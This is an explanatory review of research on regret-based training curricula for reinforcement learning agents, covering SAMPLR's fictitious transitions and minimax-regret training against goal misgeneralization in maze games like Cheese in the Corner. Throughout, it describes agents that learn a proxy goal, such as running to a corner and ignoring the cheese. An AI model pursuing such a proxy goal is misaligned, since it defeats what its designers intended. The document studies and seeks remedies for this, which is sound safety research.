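Changing the odds does no harm if the agent can work out what it is facing. Let θ′ be the hidden condition and τ everything the agent has seen and done so far. By Bayes' rule,

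P(θ′ | τ) ∝ P(θ′) × P(τ | θ′).

The curriculum changes the first factor on the right, the prior odds. The prior makes no difference if τ determines θ′, as long as the true condition has some chance of appearing in training, but the wrong prior can lead to the wrong action when τ leaves θ′ uncertain.

Jiang demonstrated the problem with a simple game. The agent goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana 30% of the time, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the apple gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

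However, a curriculum that maximizes regret doesn't keep the odds at 70 to 30. If the agent always chooses the banana, its regret is 0 on banana levels and 3 on apple levels, so the curriculum presents apple levels until the agent switches to apples. Its regret on banana levels is then 10, so the curriculum returns to those. In the experiment, the share of apple levels under PLR⊥ oscillated widely, and after 200 million steps the agents had not learned to choose the banana consistently. Agents trained with DR averaged about 1.0 because they struggled to get through the rooms, and the PLR⊥ agents earned even less.

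The problem would remain even if the oscillation stopped. At equilibrium, the agent has equal regret on apple and banana levels. If it chooses the apple with probability x, its regret is 3(1 − x) on apple levels and 10x on banana levels, and these are equal when x = 3/13. Its worst-case regret is then about 2.3, the lowest possible, so the guarantee holds. But at the true odds, which the agent will face in the world, this policy earns about 2.8, less than the 3.0 from always choosing the banana.

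The effect is larger when the decision is close. The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time, so a small shift from 70% is enough to change the answer. Jiang repeated the experiment with the apple correct 50% and 30% of the time, and the damage shrank as the probability moved further from 77%.

### SAMPLR's imaginary outcomes

The simplest solution is to let the curriculum control the rooms but always draw the correct fruit at the true odds. Jiang calls this naive grounding. It worked well in the fruit game, where agents learned to choose the banana and got through more rooms. It is less suitable for icy roads, because the curriculum can no longer give the agent extra practice on ice.

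Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) keeps that ability. PLR⊥ chooses a level, which may be unusually icy, and the agent drives on it. At every step, SAMPLR samples an arrangement of ice according to how likely it is, given the true odds and what has happened to the car so far. It then sets a second simulator to the car's current position and speed, puts the sampled ice on the road, and applies the agent's chosen action there. The agent learns from the resulting reward and next state, which Jiang calls a fictitious transition, while the drive continues on the original track.

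An agent on a very icy track skids more than usual, but it learns what to do next from fictitious transitions in which the road ahead has realistic odds of ice. Jiang proved that a policy optimal for these transitions is also optimal under the true odds, after any sequence of events that comes up in training.

SAMPLR's two main assumptions are that developers can reset the simulator to any given state and that they know the true odds. Jiang suggests learning a model of the environment if the simulator can't be reset this way, and estimating the odds from samples if they are hard to obtain. The proof also requires the curriculum to include, at least occasionally, every condition that occurs in deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that this is not guaranteed, since a teacher can devote all of training to levels with irreducible regret.

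Jiang tested SAMPLR on the Formula 1 tracks with added invisible black ice, on which the car could neither brake nor accelerate. He set the true odds of ice so that about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table shows the mean return over 10 runs, with standard errors.

| Ice in the test | DR | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds (about 6%) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
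| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

PLR⊥ had the lowest average in every row, although its gap from DR was often within the margin of error. SAMPLR did no better than naive grounding at the true odds. Its advantage appeared on icier tracks and was clearest at 40% ice, where it scored at least twice as much as any other method. No method did well at 60% ice or more. The second simulator was a perfect copy and the odds were exact, so the experiment doesn't show how well SAMPLR would work with a learned model or estimated odds.

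PLR⊥ exposed the agent to less ice than random sampling did, the opposite of what the self-driving example would suggest. Jiang's explanation is that regret grows with the size of the returns, and clear tracks produce higher returns because they are easier to drive. Even an excellent driver scores little on a badly iced track, so regret there is lower. A developer who adopts a regret-based curriculum to prepare an agent for rare dangers could therefore give it less practice with them.

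### What Jiang means by alignment

In the 2021 paper's broader impact statement, Jiang and his co-authors suggest that their methods could help make agents safer and more reliable. They also mention unemployment, biased models and automated weapons as general risks of making reinforcement learning more widely usable. The only risk they tie to their own methods is the choice of level parameters, which they call "a potential point of failure". They argue that every method for training robust agents shares this weakness, and that UED at least forces developers to state their assumptions.

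In his thesis, Jiang calls UED's robustness guarantees "misleading" in their current form, because a policy that satisfies them may be suboptimal under the real probabilities. He describes avoiding this mismatch as "an important alignment problem" and sees a conflict between letting a curriculum generate environments freely and keeping the agent's behaviour sensible and safe in a known setting.

Jiang uses "alignment" to mean the fit between a policy and the conditions of its deployment, while AI safety researchers usually mean the fit between an AI's goals and what people want. The agent in the fruit game has the right goal, eating the correct fruit, and is wrong only about how likely each fruit is to be the correct one. Neither this chapter nor the thesis's afterword mentions goal misgeneralization, and SAMPLR isn't designed to prevent it. SAMPLR corrects for things the agent can't see,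 but the mouse could see the cheese when it ran past it to the corner.

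## Does training on high-regret levels stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in any maze where it could have reached cheese elsewhere. A teacher that maximizes regret should therefore keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this idea into a theorem and tested it in three small games. Regret-based training usually did better than domain randomization (DR), but it failed when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were too rare or the teacher estimated regret poorly.

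### What makes a level distinguishing

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. If the cheese is ten steps away in the opposite direction, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets 0 instead of about 0.99, so the level is 0.9-distinguishing. The definition requires only one such policy because others may do well, such as one where the mouse touches the corner and then fetches the cheese.

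Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

DR aims for the highest average return on the training levels. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider policies within a small tolerance ε of it. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short on the true goal.

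Suppose that α = 0.01, β = 1, C = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and take a mouse that always pursues the corner in the way that is worst for the true goal:

- On 99% of training levels it loses nothing, because those levels are non-distinguishing.
- On the other 1% it loses at most 1, the full range of returns.
- Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance.
- In deployment every level is distinguishing, so it loses more than 0.9 on average.

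If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible value (the minimax regret), its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level, so some policy could play every level perfectly and the minimax regret is 0. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most 0.01 therefore has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't meet this bound, because its regret exceeds 0.9 on some levels.

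This proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so developers don't need to guess what it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

The contrast between the two objectives is weaker than it looks. The result about average return shows that failure is possible, but not how likely training is to produce the corner-seeking mouse rather than one of the many other policies within the tolerance. The same tolerance is also much harder to reach under minimax regret. A mouse that fails completely in one maze in a million is within 0.000001 of the best average, but its worst-case regret is close to 1.

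The teacher may also be imperfect. If training ends near an equilibrium in which the average regret of the teacher's levels is within δ of the maximum, the guarantee loosens from ε to ε + δ. If the teacher misses the distinguishing levels altogether, δ could be above 0.9, which would make the guarantee nearly worthless.

### Three games with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds modelled on the modified Procgen games of Langosco and colleagues. Each is a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls.

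| Game | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

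Opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is usually sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. Pursuing the wrong goal in this game mainly delays the reward, whereas in the cheese games it can mean missing the reward altogether.

The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on newly generated distinguishing levels. They compared DR with PLR⊥ and ACCEL, which replay high-regret levels. ACCEL also edits them, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

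The experiments used two estimates of regret. The ordinary one is a version of MaxMC that uses the agent's current average return instead of the critic's predictions. The other replaces the agent's best past return with the highest possible return, which a program computes exactly from the maze. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible collection orders per level. The runs with the second estimate show what better estimates might achieve.

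DR needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, 2% was enough.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact best returns succeeded in all three games at every positive proportion of distinguishing levels tested (α), down to one in 100,000. At that rate, the training settings imply that it saw only about 16 distinguishing levels among roughly 1.6 million random ones in each cheese game, though it could then fill its buffer with edited copies of them.

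The teachers' choice of levels supports this explanation. In almost every setting, distinguishing levels were more common among the chosen levels than in the generator's output. But their share of the chosen levels fell as α fell, and each of the other regret-based methods had a value of α below which its agents pursued the proxy goal.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than DR and its teacher did not favour distinguishing levels. An agent is unlikely to score well by chance when chests are scarce, so the ordinary estimate understates its regret on those levels. This bias hurt ACCEL more than PLR⊥, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom in building its buffer, which let the bias skew the buffer further.

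### Was it really the wrong goal?

An agent could also score low on distinguishing levels because it is incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested the agents on ordinary levels, where the agents performed well. They also measured how often the agents achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. Agents that missed the cheese tended to reach the corner or the dish. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the researchers could only count the keys that agents carried.

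The researchers also moved the cheese to each open square of a single maze. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally found it in more places, but some did badly when it was on particular squares. An agent that had reached minimax regret would not have these failures, so a high average on the test levels doesn't show that an agent has reached it.

Some of DR's trouble came from the design of the games. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input showed each position once, all the methods, including DR, were fairly robust even at small α. Repeating the dish's position made DR much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

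All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones took about twice as long because they also had to evaluate candidate levels. This extra computing time can't explain their whole advantage over DR. With more training in Cheese on a Dish, DR gradually learned the right goal at α = 0.001, but at lower values of α, 1.5 billion steps were not enough for it to match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

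### If training contains no distinguishing levels

ACCEL succeeded at α = 0 only when the researchers let its edits move the cheese to any open square or switch a level between having many keys and having many chests.

This is an advantage if developers find it easier to write broad edits than to choose a good training distribution. But the edits have to change the feature that separates the two goals. A developer who allows edits to move the cheese has already supplied the variation that the generator lacked.

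The distinguishing levels don't have to cover every situation the agent will meet. In another experiment, these rare levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Some regret-based agents still learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while agents trained with domain randomization (DR) did badly at every region size tested.

### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once developers have identified distinguishing levels, they can train on them. They suggest simulators and learned world models as sources of varied levels, and concede that other methods may be needed if no distinguishing level is available before deployment.

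They also assume that the reward is correct on those levels, which are the unusual cases where a designer is likely to make mistakes. Suppose a faulty function gave the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere. Running to the corner would then have little or no measured regret, and training would reinforce the wrong goal.

The agent observes the whole level in these games, but this assumption rarely holds elsewhere. Without it, the guarantee loosens by the difference between the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve and the smallest average regret possible on the deployment levels. For the earlier mix of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1 if deployment contains only ordinary mazes. The guarantee then rules nothing out, because regret in those mazes cannot exceed 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with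 a staged refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

Regret itself may be the wrong measure of danger. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring performance against the best possible policy, because a policy can fall short of the best and still be beneficial. They list the 2025 study among the work that does this. They would compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. Two agents can have the same regret even if one is a mouse that sits in the corner, leaving the world roughly as it was, and the other does serious damage. A regret bound of 0.01 also permits a 1% chance of losing everything, which may be unacceptable if human lives are at stake.

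### Would stronger AI make the method safer?

Many ways of improving an agent could make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of reward. A better world model would help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret training could avoid this pattern, because more capable AI systems should also make more capable teachers, which would be better at finding or creating the rare situations in which an agent's goal fails. The experiments give this some support, since results generally improved with the more flexible teacher and the exact best returns.

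However, a stronger teacher mainly solves the search problem. It can't correct a mistaken reward function or show the agent facts the agent can't observe. It may also need a good estimate of the best possible return to benefit from its extra power. In Keys and Chests, the more flexible teacher did worse than the simpler one when both used the ordinary estimate. More capable AI might improve those estimates too, but the experiments didn't test that.

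### Other remedies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an alternative objective, maximizing the agent's lowest return, still permits goal misgeneralization if even the best policy scores poorly on some levels. A teacher that selects levels with low returns can pick ones where the mouse ignores the cheese, but it can also pick unsolvable ones. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the return-minimizing teachers' buffers were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents did badly even on levels where the two goals agreed.

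As of the 2025 study, no one had tested whether learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves some of the time, prevents goal misgeneralization. The score is 0 on levels the agent never solves, so it could help only while the mouse still occasionally reached cheese away from the corner.

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help after deployment, which doesn't require training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin always at the far right. When uncertain, it could let an expert choose its action. The expert was a second agent trained with coins in random places.

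Asking for help improved the results, but the agent tended to ask too late. When it judged uncertainty from its own action probabilities, it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than relying on action probabilities, and about as well as the best method that looked for unusual observations.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate network on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. With the game's images as input, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the original agent's internal features as input, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent didn't represent the coin, so no method based on its internal state could detect that the coin had moved. Training on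 distinguishing levels might also help with this, because representing the coin would help the agent earn more reward on those levels.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can learn from a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Both its total regret and its number of requests grow more slowly than time. The result requires a mentor and an agent that can transfer knowledge between similar situations, but an agent that doesn't represent the coin may be unable to tell which situations are similar. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes a large language model as the source of feedback.

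### How goals form during training

Other groups don't appear to have replicated the 2025 experiments yet, but two later studies help explain them. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, including Farrugia-Roberts, trained agents in a simplified Cheese in the Corner without interior walls. In one run, the mouse first moved up and left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Average regret fell sharply at each transition, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

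Their theory describes an idealized learner that prefers a simple policy until it has seen enough episodes to justify a more complex one. The switch comes after n episodes, where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

If the cheese is rarely away from the corner, ignoring it adds little to average regret, so the agent switches goals late. If levels with the cheese away from the corner were ten times as common, the switch would come roughly ten times sooner. This would explain why a teacher that replays such levels can change the agent's goal within a fixed training budget. However, Elliott and colleagues didn't use such a teacher, and they haven't yet established exactly how their idealized learner relates to ordinary training.

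Timing may also matter because early training can have a lasting effect on an agent's preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one target and then another. They often kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features the new target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents also learned less about what was new in the second. A teacher that finds distinguishing levels only late in training might therefore leave some of the proxy goal in place. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help developers decide which distinguishing levels to include from the start.
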